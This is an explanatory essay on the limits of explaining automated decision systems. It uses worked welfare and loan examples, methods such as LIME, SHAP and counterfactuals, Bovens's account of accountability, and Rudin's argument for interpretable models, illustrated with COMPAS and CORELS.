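# The Limits of Explaining AI Systems: Transparency, Interpretability and Accountability

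## What opacity, explanation and accountability mean

Organisations now use automated systems in decisions about bail, credit, hiring, medical cover and welfare, and the people affected often cannot find out how a decision was made. Computer scientists working on explainable or interpretable AI try to make such systems understandable. Lawyers and political scientists study accountability, or how to make those who hold power answer for how they use it. Many people hope that explainable systems will lead to accountable organisations, because once somebody can inspect a system, or get it to produce reasons, its makers and users will have to answer for the results. These systems range from scoring formulas with a few inputs to large language models, which generate text, and agents, which use such models to carry out tasks in several steps.

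In an invented case, a welfare agency buys a fraud-risk score from a software vendor. The vendor built its model, a mathematical rule that turns facts about a person into a number, from past cases that investigators had marked as fraudulent or honest. A caseworker sees a claimant's high score and stops her housing benefit. The claimant appeals to a tribunal.

Suppose for now that the model is very simple. It adds 3 points for each change of address in the past two years and 2 points for each late income report, and it flags anyone with 10 points or more. The claimant moved twice and filed two reports late, so her score is (3 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 10.

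### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the people who need to know how it works cannot find out. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the scale and complexity of the model itself. All three can arise in the claimant's appeal. The vendor may refuse to hand over the formula because it is a trade secret. If the tribunal orders the vendor to produce it, the claimant and her lawyer may be unable to read the code. And if the real model combines 900 inputs through hundreds of branching rules, the vendor's own engineers can read every line and still be unable to tell her why she scored 10.

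Only complexity is a property of the model. A court order can end the secrecy, and a statistician working for the claimant can supply the missing skill, but neither changes the model's 900 inputs.

The Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), uses much the same division for current systems and counts language models among the technically complex ones. Even with a complex system, engineers can describe what data went in, how they tested it and how often it errs. Cofone regards deliberate secrecy as the most consequential of the three. His example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after hospital. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court ordered it to produce policies, training materials, staff performance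 records and the workings of its internal AI review board, without needing to order publication of the source code.

The phrase "black box" blurs these differences because people use it for models that are too complicated for a person to follow, models that someone keeps secret, and models that are both. The two-line formula above is a black box to the claimant as long as the vendor keeps it secret.

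### Transparency, interpretability and explanation after the fact

In policy debates, transparency broadly means disclosing information about a system's code, data, design, use and results. An agency can publish much of this without anyone understanding the model. An interpretable model is built under constraints, such as a small number of inputs or whole-number weights, so that people can follow how it computes its output, though only those with access to the model can do so.

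In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He used "transparency" more narrowly, to mean an understanding of how the model works, and distinguished three separate senses of the word.

The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. The two-line formula meets this standard, but a weighted sum of 900 inputs does not, although its arithmetic is no harder. For this reason, Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than a long list of rules. He also noted that a decision tree may be enormous while the path through it for any one case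 is short. The claimant could therefore trace her own path for her appeal, even if the tree were too large for any auditor to survey as a whole.

Decomposability is a less demanding requirement that each input, weight and calculation make intuitive sense by itself, as "3 points per change of address" does. An input called "neighbourhood index 7" would not meet it. Lipton warned that even sensible-looking weights can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

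Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Transparency in this sense does little for the claimant, though an agency that retrains its score every year has reason to care about it. The meanings of the terms have since shifted somewhat. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models under the same three headings, but uses algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical route from input to output can be examined, which is a property of the finished model rather than its training.

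A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. The explanation may be a paragraph of text, a heat map over an image, a set of similar past cases, or a simple formula that imitates the model near one case. This approach is attractive because developers can keep a complex model that predicts well. Lipton pointed out that people are interpretable only in this way, since how they decide may differ from how they explain their decisions. He also warned that admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to justify choices that disguised discrimination, and that a developer who tunes explanations until they satisfy people may likewise, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

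An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. Here the model, *f*, is the vendor's complex one, and the explanation, *g*, is a simple formula that imitates *f* for claimants like this one. A common measure of fidelity is the share of those claimants for whom *g* and *f* give the same result. If the share is 90 percent, then for one claimant in ten the formula gives a different result from the model it is supposed to explain. Agreement on results is also a fairly weak test, because *g* may flag the same claimant as *f* based on different facts.

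A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. If the claimant had filed one more report on time, she would have scored 8 and kept her benefit. She would also have kept it if she had moved house one time fewer, which would have given her a score of 7. Which change is "smallest" therefore depends on how one weighs a house move against a late report.

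The vendor could also have sold a different model. The Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film about witnesses with conflicting stories, is the set of different models that fit the same data about equally well. If the best model misclassifies 12 percent of past cases and the vendor will accept one percentage point more, every model with an error of 13 percent or less belongs to the set. One of them might count rent arrears instead of house moves and might not flag this claimant. "You scored 10 because you moved twice and filed late" would then be a faithful explanation of the vendor's model, but it would not explain why she was scored by that model instead of the other one.

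### Accountability as a relation

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), was writing about the European Union and not about software, but researchers on algorithms have since adopted his definition widely. He thought the word had turned into "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed something narrower. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, the forum being the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. In the claimant's case the agency is the actor and the tribunal the forum, and the relation unfolds in steps:

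1. The agency has to give an account. It informs the tribunal of what it did, and explains and justifies it.
2. The tribunal questions the agency. Are the facts right, and why should a change of address count against anyone?
3. The tribunal passes judgment on the agency's conduct.
4. The agency may face consequences, such as an order to restore the benefit.

An explanation of the model provides only part of the first step. From it, the tribunal can learn how the score came to be 10, but not why the agency bought the score or why officials there thought that 10 points justified stopping somebody's rent money. Bovens's actor has to justify its conduct, which includes those decisions.

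The form of the explanation determines whether it is useful at the questioning step. Lipton suggested that people can contest an automated decision only if the explanation rests on claims that someone could disprove. A claimant told that she filed two reports late may have receipts showing otherwise, but she has nothing to check if she is told that her profile resembles that of high-risk claimants.

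Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens included them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, separates accountability from a voluntary release of information. The sanction can be informal, and it can come from a body other than the one that hears the account. An ombudsman often has no power to punish, but can expose a failure to a parliament that can punish it. For similar reasons, Bovens did not count transparency as accountability. If the agency put its model on a website, nobody in particular would be responsible for examining it.

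Besides a tribunal, forums such as audit offices, elected councils, professional bodies and claimants' associations may want an account from the agency, and they will want different things. The tribunal needs to know whether this decision was lawful, while an audit office would rather see error rates across all claimants. Politicians also use "accountable" to praise an official who is open and means well. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), calls this accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, the kind the claimant needs, through which a forum can hold an actor to account.

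Whether the software itself could be the actor matters more now that a language model can write a fluent paragraph of reasons for every flag. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that an AI system cannot be the actor because it has no legal personhood. They treat it as a "proxy actor" in an audit, which lets them use its written reasons as evidence about the training data and design choices behind it. The people who made those choices are still the ones who can face consequences.

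### Blame, answering and paying

People arguing about harm also tend to confuse who is to blame, who has to answer for it, and who has to pay. Blame has the most demanding conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three that most theories share: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, was able to know the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. A caseworker may lack both the knowledge and the freedom if nobody has told her about the score's errors and her manager insists that she follow it.

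A person can have a duty to account for a harm without being to blame for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, note that a forum may call on someone because of their position or ability to explain, even if they are not directly responsible for the harm. The agency's director can owe the tribunal an account of a decision she never saw. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise distinguish culpability from the duty to explain oneself, and assign public officials a separate duty to explain their actions to a public forum.

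Liability, the duty to compensate, can exist without either. Under strict liability, a party pays for certain harms without proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it where so many people contributed to a system that blame is hard to assign. The cost then falls on whoever could best have prevented the harm, rather than on the victim. But a vendor could compensate the claimant in full without explaining anything.

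Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs and no one meets the usual conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies produced such gaps long before that.

### The responsibility chain

A decision like the claimant's passes through a sequence of people and organisations, called the responsibility chain, and anyone seeking to assign blame or get a remedy has to trace the decision back through it. The chain begins with the investigators whose old files became the training data. The vendor's developers choose the inputs and build the model, and its sales staff describe what the model can do. A procurement officer at the agency accepts the description. A manager sets the threshold at 10 points and writes the instructions for staff, and the caseworker acts on the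 flag. The claimant loses her benefit. The tribunal reviews the decision, and beyond it are the higher courts and the legislature.

According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers in such a chain tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality, and some risks arise only when one party's product is combined with another's. For example, the vendor may have designed the score to pick out files for a second look, while the agency treated it as grounds for stopping payment. Either choice alone might have done little damage.

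Each party can then blame another. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reports that in hiring, vendors present their tools as neutral while employers rely on the vendors' assurances that the tools comply with the law. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment. In welfare, discretion has also shifted. Caseworkers used to have wide discretion and dealt with claimants in person, but digital systems have moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors in the United States who could not or would not explain why the benefit systems they ran had failed.

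A forum has some ways around this. Bovens observed that a court can treat the whole organisation as a single actor instead of searching for the guilty official. That works within the agency but less well between the agency and its vendor. *Computer Says No* (2021) instead adopts the information scholar Maranke Wieringa's account, in which many actors in a network each owe an explanation for their own stage of the system's life. An explanation of the score would cover only part of the developers' stage.

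### Five views of what would help

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what the claimant most needs. Some say she needs reasons, because without them she cannot tell whether she has anything to contest. On this view, explanations serve accountability directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would have the agency replace its black box with an interpretable model, so that nobody has to trust an approximation made afterwards. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, object that seeing inside a system is not the same as governing it. Others would have a regulator test and license the scoring system without requiring any explanation, just as doctors may prescribe a medicine because it did well in trials, without knowing exactly how it works. Still others think even an excellent explanation will achieve little for her unless someone along the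 chain is obliged to answer.

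## The case for explaining automated decisions

Early calls for algorithmic transparency came mainly from people worried about secrecy. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale studied American credit bureaus, search engines and banks, which gather intimate details about people while hiding how they use them. He saw this imbalance as a form of power, which firms protect with passwords, trade secrecy, confidentiality agreements and sometimes obfuscation, such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale called the result opacity and defined it as "remediable incomprehensibility". His definition is narrower than Burrell's because it covers only what somebody could fix.

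Outsiders cannot correct faulty data or a defective model that a firm keeps hidden. Pasquale argued that secrecy also protects firms from public anger, and so from serious punishment. He cited a $22.5 million fine against Google that the US Federal Trade Commission had promoted as a record, although it equaled about four hours of the company's revenue. He thought politicians faced no backlash for such small penalties because voters could not understand what the companies had done.

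*Interview on the Black Box Society* (Joseph and Pasquale, 2014) gives the example of a lender that charges 15 percent interest to anyone who has defaulted before, because such people often default again. The lender does not ask whether the borrower refused to pay or had a medical emergency in the family. If discriminatory interest rates caused the earlier default, the new rate repeats the unfairness and makes another default more likely. A borrower can object to this only if she knows the lender's rule.

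Pasquale did not expect disclosure to be enough. Financiers had responded to earlier disclosure rules by making their transactions more complex, so he treated transparency as a step towards making firms intelligible. He wanted regulators to limit complexity that prevents understanding without improving efficiency much.

In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*, the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos wrote that he thought publishing full source code was usually overkill. He wanted disclosures about algorithms to resemble crash-test results, which carmakers publish without revealing how they engineered the car. A lender, for instance, would disclose who designed its score and who answers for it, how good the data are, which inputs the model uses and with what weights, how often it errs, and whether the lender is using an algorithm at all. He also proposed letting members of the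 public submit test data to a government algorithm and see the results. They could submit two records that differ only in race and compare the outcomes.

Reporters can sometimes work out a hidden rule by comparing inputs with outputs. According to Diakopoulos's earlier report, Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), the *Wall Street Journal* found that distance from a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the pattern in online prices at Staples, an office-supplies chain. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign was tailoring emails by age, but learned after the election that the campaign had used donation history, which was correlated with age. Outsiders can detect a pattern this way, but they may need inside help to learn what produced it. Diakopoulos wrote that transparency can facilitate accountability. Because organisations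 use disclosure to manage their image, he looked to regulation and routine audits to force them to disclose damaging information.

### Three explanations of one refused loan

Disclosing a model's inputs and weights helps only if people can follow the model. For models too complicated to follow, computer scientists have developed post-hoc explanation methods. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are among the best known. These methods are easiest to understand when applied to a model simple enough to check by hand.

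Suppose a lender measures income and debt in units of 10,000 and computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt.

The lender approves anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 30,000 scores (2 × 5) − (3 × 3) = 1, so the lender refuses her.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) treats the lender's model as a black box that it can query but not read. It invents applicants who resemble the real one and records their scores. Someone with income 5.5 and debt 3 scores 2, and someone with income 5 and debt 2.5 scores 2.5. LIME then looks for a simple formula that reproduces these scores, giving more weight to the invented applicants who are closest to the real one. If *f* is the lender's model, *g* the simple formula and π(z) the closeness of an invented applicant z, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

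Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity.

The penalty keeps *g* short, for example by limiting it to a few inputs. Here the lender's model is already a short linear formula, so LIME can recover it exactly. Each extra unit of income adds 2 points, and each extra unit of debt removes 3.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. If the reference is an average applicant with income 5 and debt 2, who scores 4, the gap is 1 − 4 = −3. SHAP replaces the average applicant's values with the real applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes. Raising debt from 2 to 3 lowers the score by 3, while replacing income changes nothing because both applicants have income 5. SHAP therefore assigns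 −3 to debt and 0 to income.

Both methods give −3 for debt, but LIME's figure is the effect of one more unit of debt, while SHAP's is the effect of this applicant's whole difference from the average, which happens to be one unit. If her debt were 4, LIME would still give −3 and SHAP would give −6. Income matters a good deal in this model, and SHAP gives it 0 only because hers is average. If the lender compared her with a typical successful applicant who has income 7 and debt 2, SHAP would assign −4 to income and −3 to debt.

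A counterfactual explanation gives a rejected loan applicant a target. If her debts had been 10,000 lower, she would have scored 4 and the lender would have approved the loan. An income 15,000 higher would have had the same effect, but that is a larger change in money terms.

### Why real models are harder to explain

In the lender's formula, each unit of debt always lowers the score by 3 points. In a complex model, the effect may depend on how much debt the person already has. Suppose each unit lowers the score by 3 points up to a debt of 3.5 and by 6 points beyond it. If LIME generates only applicants very close to the real one, it will estimate a drop of 3 points per unit. With a wider neighbourhood, the estimate will be between 3 and 6, and whoever runs the method chooses the width.

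The effect of one input may also depend on another. Suppose the lender deducts 2 further points from anyone with both an income below 5 and a debt above 2, and a second applicant has income 4 and debt 3. Starting from the average applicant, changing the debt to 3 lowers the score by 3 points, and then changing the income to 4 lowers it by 4. In the opposite order, the income change lowers the score by 2 and the debt change lowers it by 5. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns −4 to debt and −3 to income. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so the software has to estimate the averages unless the model's structure simplifies the calculation.

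Similarly, when a model has hundreds of inputs, there may be hundreds of counterfactuals (small changes that would reverse a refusal). Some of these, such as being five years younger, are useless. Where *g* only approximates *f*, its fidelity is no longer guaranteed, so researchers have to test it.

Even a rough explanation can expose a bad model. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels an animal a wolf. If LIME highlights the snow in the background, the user has good reason to think the model is relying on the background rather than the animal.

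### Reasons for the person who decides

Many writers assume that explanations help with responsibility without saying how. Baum and colleagues try to supply the missing steps. By accountability they mean deserving blame, which is different from Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an AI-supported decision wrongs someone and the stakes are high, there should be a person whom the victim can rightly blame.
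2. Often, the only person who can fill that role is a human who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision.
3. People are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, including what makes it wrong.
4. Someone who acts on an unexplained recommendation is often not in that position.
5. So the human who decides often needs an explanation of the recommendation.

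Baum and colleagues' main example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses a hiring system that ranks April, a Black applicant, too low because of her race and gender. They want April to have someone to blame, partly because people like Herbert are more careful when they could be blamed. They also appeal to justice. If nobody is responsible, April is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong given how many people helped to build and run the system that harmed her.

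Baum and colleagues think that people in April's position often cannot blame the developers or whoever bought the system. So many people contributed that it may be impossible to say who was at fault, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this particular output. The developers may even have built the least biased system possible, which still goes wrong for a rare combination of characteristics. The argument for explanations has exceptions. A self-driving car may leave no time for a human to consider an explanation, and a film recommendation does not matter enough to need one.

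Suppose Herbert follows the recommendation. An accreditation body has approved the system, so he reasonably believes it is unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not responsible for the discrimination. If an explanation showed that the ranking depended on her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university was historically Black and question the ranking.

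His position is worse if he disagrees with the system. He has put April among the top three candidates, and the system has not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary whether or not he follows the recommendation. Baum and colleagues argue that this leaves Herbert in a dilemma, since the recommendation is pointless when he agrees with it and he cannot use it responsibly when he disagrees.

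Agreement from a reliable and independent source can reasonably make a person more confident, so that conclusion is a little hasty. Herbert might also settle a disagreement by asking which of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept this where the track records clearly differ, but they point out that in hiring it is hard even to tell who was right.

Baum and colleagues prefer explanations that give the system's reasons, meaning the facts that counted for and against a recommendation and the weight of each. A counterfactual can leave these unclear. Suppose Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. The system may have treated the bribe as a mark against April's character, or it may only have stopped giving her credit for the degree. Herbert might accept only one of these reasons. Baum and colleagues admit that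 many current systems contain nothing that people can easily read as a reason, but they hope that a simpler model imitating the system could supply approximate reasons. Their argument gives developers a motive to build such explanations but does not show that developers can build them.

Their argument comes closer than any other in this debate to treating explanation as sufficient. They conclude that in many disagreements where Herbert's own reasons are inconclusive, he can bear direct responsibility "just in case" he has a suitable explanation, a phrase philosophers use to mean "if and only if". But the claim covers only those cases, and it concerns whether blaming Herbert would be fair, not whether anyone will question him. The explanation goes to Herbert, and April may never see it. In Bovens's terms, it enables Herbert, the actor, to give an account but does not create a forum that can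 demand one.

### Reasons for the person affected

April and the refused borrower have their own uses for an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that they have a moral right to one, whether or not the law grants it. On the theory of rights she adopts, a right limits what decision-makers may do and must meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, it must do so better than the alternatives, and its burdens must be tolerable to everyone concerned.

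Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to have a say in the rules that govern them, to plan their lives to meet those rules, and to contest mistakes and unfair treatment. Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without learning the charge, can do none of these things. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is weighty wherever an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. One of her examples is the school system in Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model for rating teachers in 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

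People need different explanations for different purposes. To contest a decision or comment on a rule, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Our borrower would learn that the lender counts debt more heavily than income, and why it thinks this is appropriate. To plan, she needs to know what generally causes the results the rule rewards, such as which habits make borrowers more likely to repay.

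Vredenburgh's version concerns borrowers in general, whereas a counterfactual concerns the model. Its advantage is that it encourages people to become better borrowers rather than to improve whatever figures the model happens to use. Still, an applicant who needs the money this month may find a counterfactual more useful, such as being told to pay off 10,000 of debt.

Vredenburgh argues that most people need an explanation, as well as evidence of unfairness, to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result alone. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father, and that unless they know why an employer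 thinks a test result is relevant, they will not see that there is anything to contest.

However, the evidence in this case was enough for a complaint once an expert looked at it, so other applicants may lack expertise as much as explanations. Vredenburgh partly concedes this, because she wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates along with their explanations.

Vredenburgh responds to an objection about cost. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, an accurate one may be too complex for them to use, and tailoring one to every individual would be very expensive. She would require only a high-level description of the rules, with experts to help people apply it, and argues that this is often enough. For example, an Australian scheme for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Once campaigners had publicised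 this method, seasonal workers could challenge their debts without a detailed account of how the system had processed their own cases.

Some systems are too complex even for a useful high-level description. Vredenburgh's answer for these systems depends on the stakes. If a decision seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to comply with it. When institutions distribute benefits, such as jobs, she allows more abstract explanations, provided that competitors are equally well placed to understand the criteria.

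In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) distinguish several meanings of a "right to an explanation" and argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Their argument covers explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions, which are what a benefit claimant would most naturally ask for.

Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to plan and to contest decisions effectively, but she denies that explanations are sufficient. A person who learns why the state stopped her benefits still needs an appeals process to get the decision overturned. That process does little for people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

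### Why accuracy does not replace an explanation

These arguments may not persuade someone who cares mainly about results. If a lender's model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did, insisting on an explainable model could leave borrowers worse off. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, tries to answer this objection by appealing to results as well. He points out that a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings, so the outcome can be more or less accurate than the system.

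In one experiment, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. They were right 53.9 percent of the time, slightly less than the 55.5 percent for people without the system, because they kept their own answer in 72 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it. Trusting a system too much can also lead to worse decisions. In another study, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with a system that was 85 percent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75 percent accurate.

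Buijsman infers that people need to see a system's reasons to know when to rely on it. The experiments show that people's decisions can be less accurate than the output of the system they are using, but not that explanations would prevent this. Buijsman concedes that when researchers gave people importance scores for each input, or counterfactuals, results improved little or not at all. He replies that the participants did not understand the systems any better either, so these studies are weak evidence about the value of real understanding. The reply is reasonable, but his case then depends on a few studies in which explanations, some of them tailored to the task, did reduce overreliance. He also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results in practice, there is no objection to it based on outcomes.

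His argument about correcting mistakes afterwards is stronger. Our borrower may agree with every figure in her file and still object that the lender treats a student loan like a gambling debt. To make that objection, she needs to know the lender's reasoning, which she couldn't learn from her data or an accuracy figure. Developers face a similar problem when they try to repair a system without knowing why it failed.

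Buijsman also endorses Vredenburgh's argument and a related one by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who holds that those who exercise power through AI must explain themselves for that power to be legitimate. But requiring every system in high-stakes use to be explainable would force organisations to give up many of the most capable ones, since current methods cannot properly explain them. Buijsman proposes that organisations should instead be able to explain the decision. An opaque system may then support the person deciding, but it should not largely replace that person by producing something close to the final decision for a human to check.

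He describes three working arrangements of this kind. In one, a system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not predict whether the patient has sepsis, so the doctor can justify the diagnosis from test results. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and either could send the patient for follow-up. At a health insurer, a system pays the claims that score well and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Our lender could copy the insurer by approving high-scoring applications automatically and sending the rest to a loan officer who never sees the score and has to write down her own reasons.

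This would give the refused borrower an explanation she could challenge, and the lender could keep its opaque model. But the model would still determine, without explanation, who gets a loan at once and who has to satisfy a loan officer. Similarly, a woman flagged only by the AI system would go for further tests because of an output that no one could explain. Buijsman accepts that false alarms in screening can do serious harm, but relies on a human making the eventual diagnosis. That protects patients from an unexplained diagnosis, but not from the worry and tests that come before it.

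## Rudin's case for interpretable models

Buijsman would let an organisation keep an opaque model as long as somebody can explain the final decision. Cynthia Rudin doubts that the organisation needs one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she argued that for decisions about matters like bail, parole and medical treatment, developers should build models people can follow instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards.

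Rudin counts both complicated models and secret ones as black boxes, but they pose different problems for an investigator. Outsiders at least know which inputs a complicated public model uses and can study its parts, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple secret one. A vendor that wants to keep its formula secret also has a reason to make it longer, because a competitor could easily work out a short formula from its results.

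### Five objections to explaining black boxes

Rudin's first argument is that interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones, at least for data in which each column means something, such as age or number of convictions. People usually justify explanation methods by assuming that the most accurate models are too complex to understand. She noted that the American defence research agency DARPA had illustrated this supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with a graph that had no data behind it. Her own view came from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms she tried differed in performance by 1 percent at most. Because her team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing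 the algorithm did.

She also objected that explanations are not faithful to the model they describe, an argument examined below. Even a faithful explanation may leave out too much. One example is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that affected a model's output. Rudin showed two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a husky, one explaining why it might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute. A map can reveal that a model is relying on the wrong part of an image, like the snow behind Baum and colleagues' wolf, but when the model relies on the right part, the map does not show how the model uses it.

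Her fourth objection concerns facts that are not in the database. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests, but it is hard to decide how far this should change a risk score without seeing what the score already includes. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use widely, does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspected that many judges do not know this. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found a defendant with no earlier offences who had received the lowest possible score despite being charged with kidnapping. A printed warning on the form would solve part of this problem, but a judge who wants to adjust the score for the kidnapping also needs to know how many points it gives for other factors.

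Finally, Rudin argued that a black box with an explanation attached makes the process more complicated, and so more prone to human error. Staff have more data to enter, and engineers have to find faults in two models instead of one.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin wrote that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation is a separate model that is meant to reproduce what the black box does.
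2. If it did this perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation and throw the black box away.
3. In that case, the original model would have been interpretable all along.
4. So if a model really is too complicated to follow, any explanation that people can follow must differ from it somewhere.

Rudin concluded that even if explanations agree with a black box 90 percent of the time, people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong should not trust the explanations or the black box.

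The argument works for an explanation that tries to cover every case, which is how the first step defines one. An explanation that covers less can still be true, as an example in an appendix to Rudin's own article shows. A lender might have hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan, any one of which is enough. One ground is that the applicant has missed a payment recently and has missed a high proportion of payments overall. If that describes her, the lender can give her this ground alone. It is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, whatever else is in her file, even though it leaves out nearly all of the model. Rudin presented this as an advantage of one type of interpretable model.

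Counterfactuals can also be exactly right about a black box. A lender can reduce the debt in an applicant's file, run the model again and confirm that the refusal turns into an approval. Rudin objects to counterfactuals mainly because they may not help the applicant. One applicant would find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, and the lender does not know which would be easier for whom. Her claim should therefore be the narrower one that an explanation can be simple, complete and exactly right only if the model itself is simple.

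Rudin has another argument about fidelity that this correction does not affect. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record and does not use race. Because race is correlated with both in American data, an imitation that uses race might give nearly the same predictions. It would produce explanations like "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black", which would be false about the original model however well the predictions matched. Rudin proposed calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This case also weakens the third step of her main argument, since an imitation could match every prediction and still not describe how the original model worked.

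### COMPAS and the three-rule list

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it using criminological research and expert judgment rather than machine learning. The software combines official records with answers to a 137-item questionnaire and gives each person scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of a new offence.

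To find out whether courts need anything so elaborate, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, wrote an algorithm called CORELS. It searches for the best short list of if-then rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

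1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. If not, but the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If not, but the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. For everyone else, predict no arrest.

Rule lists from CORELS were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0 percent, in tests on people whose records CORELS had not used to build the lists. Their rates of false alarms and missed cases were also similar. Neither is very accurate, since both are wrong for about a third of the people they assess.

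Anyone can apply the list by hand. It predicts an arrest for a woman of 22 with two prior offences but not for a woman of 24 with the same record. It also predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even those with no prior offences, and a defence lawyer would object to that. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a reply to critics, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) wrote that they did not recommend using the list, but valued the fact that people could see what it computes and criticise it. Angelino and colleagues also warned against basing policy on such lists, partly because the algorithm gives false alarms and missed cases equal weight.

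CORELS chooses the list that minimises

error + λ × size,

where the error is the share of people in the training data whom the list misclassifies, the size is the number of rules, and λ (lambda) is the price of each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. With 7,000 people in the data, the new rule would have to correct at least 70 mistakes. A three-rule list with an error of 33 percent would score 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A ten-rule list with an error of 30 percent would score 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and lose, despite making fewer mistakes. For the comparison with COMPAS, Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005, so each rule had to earn only half a percentage point.

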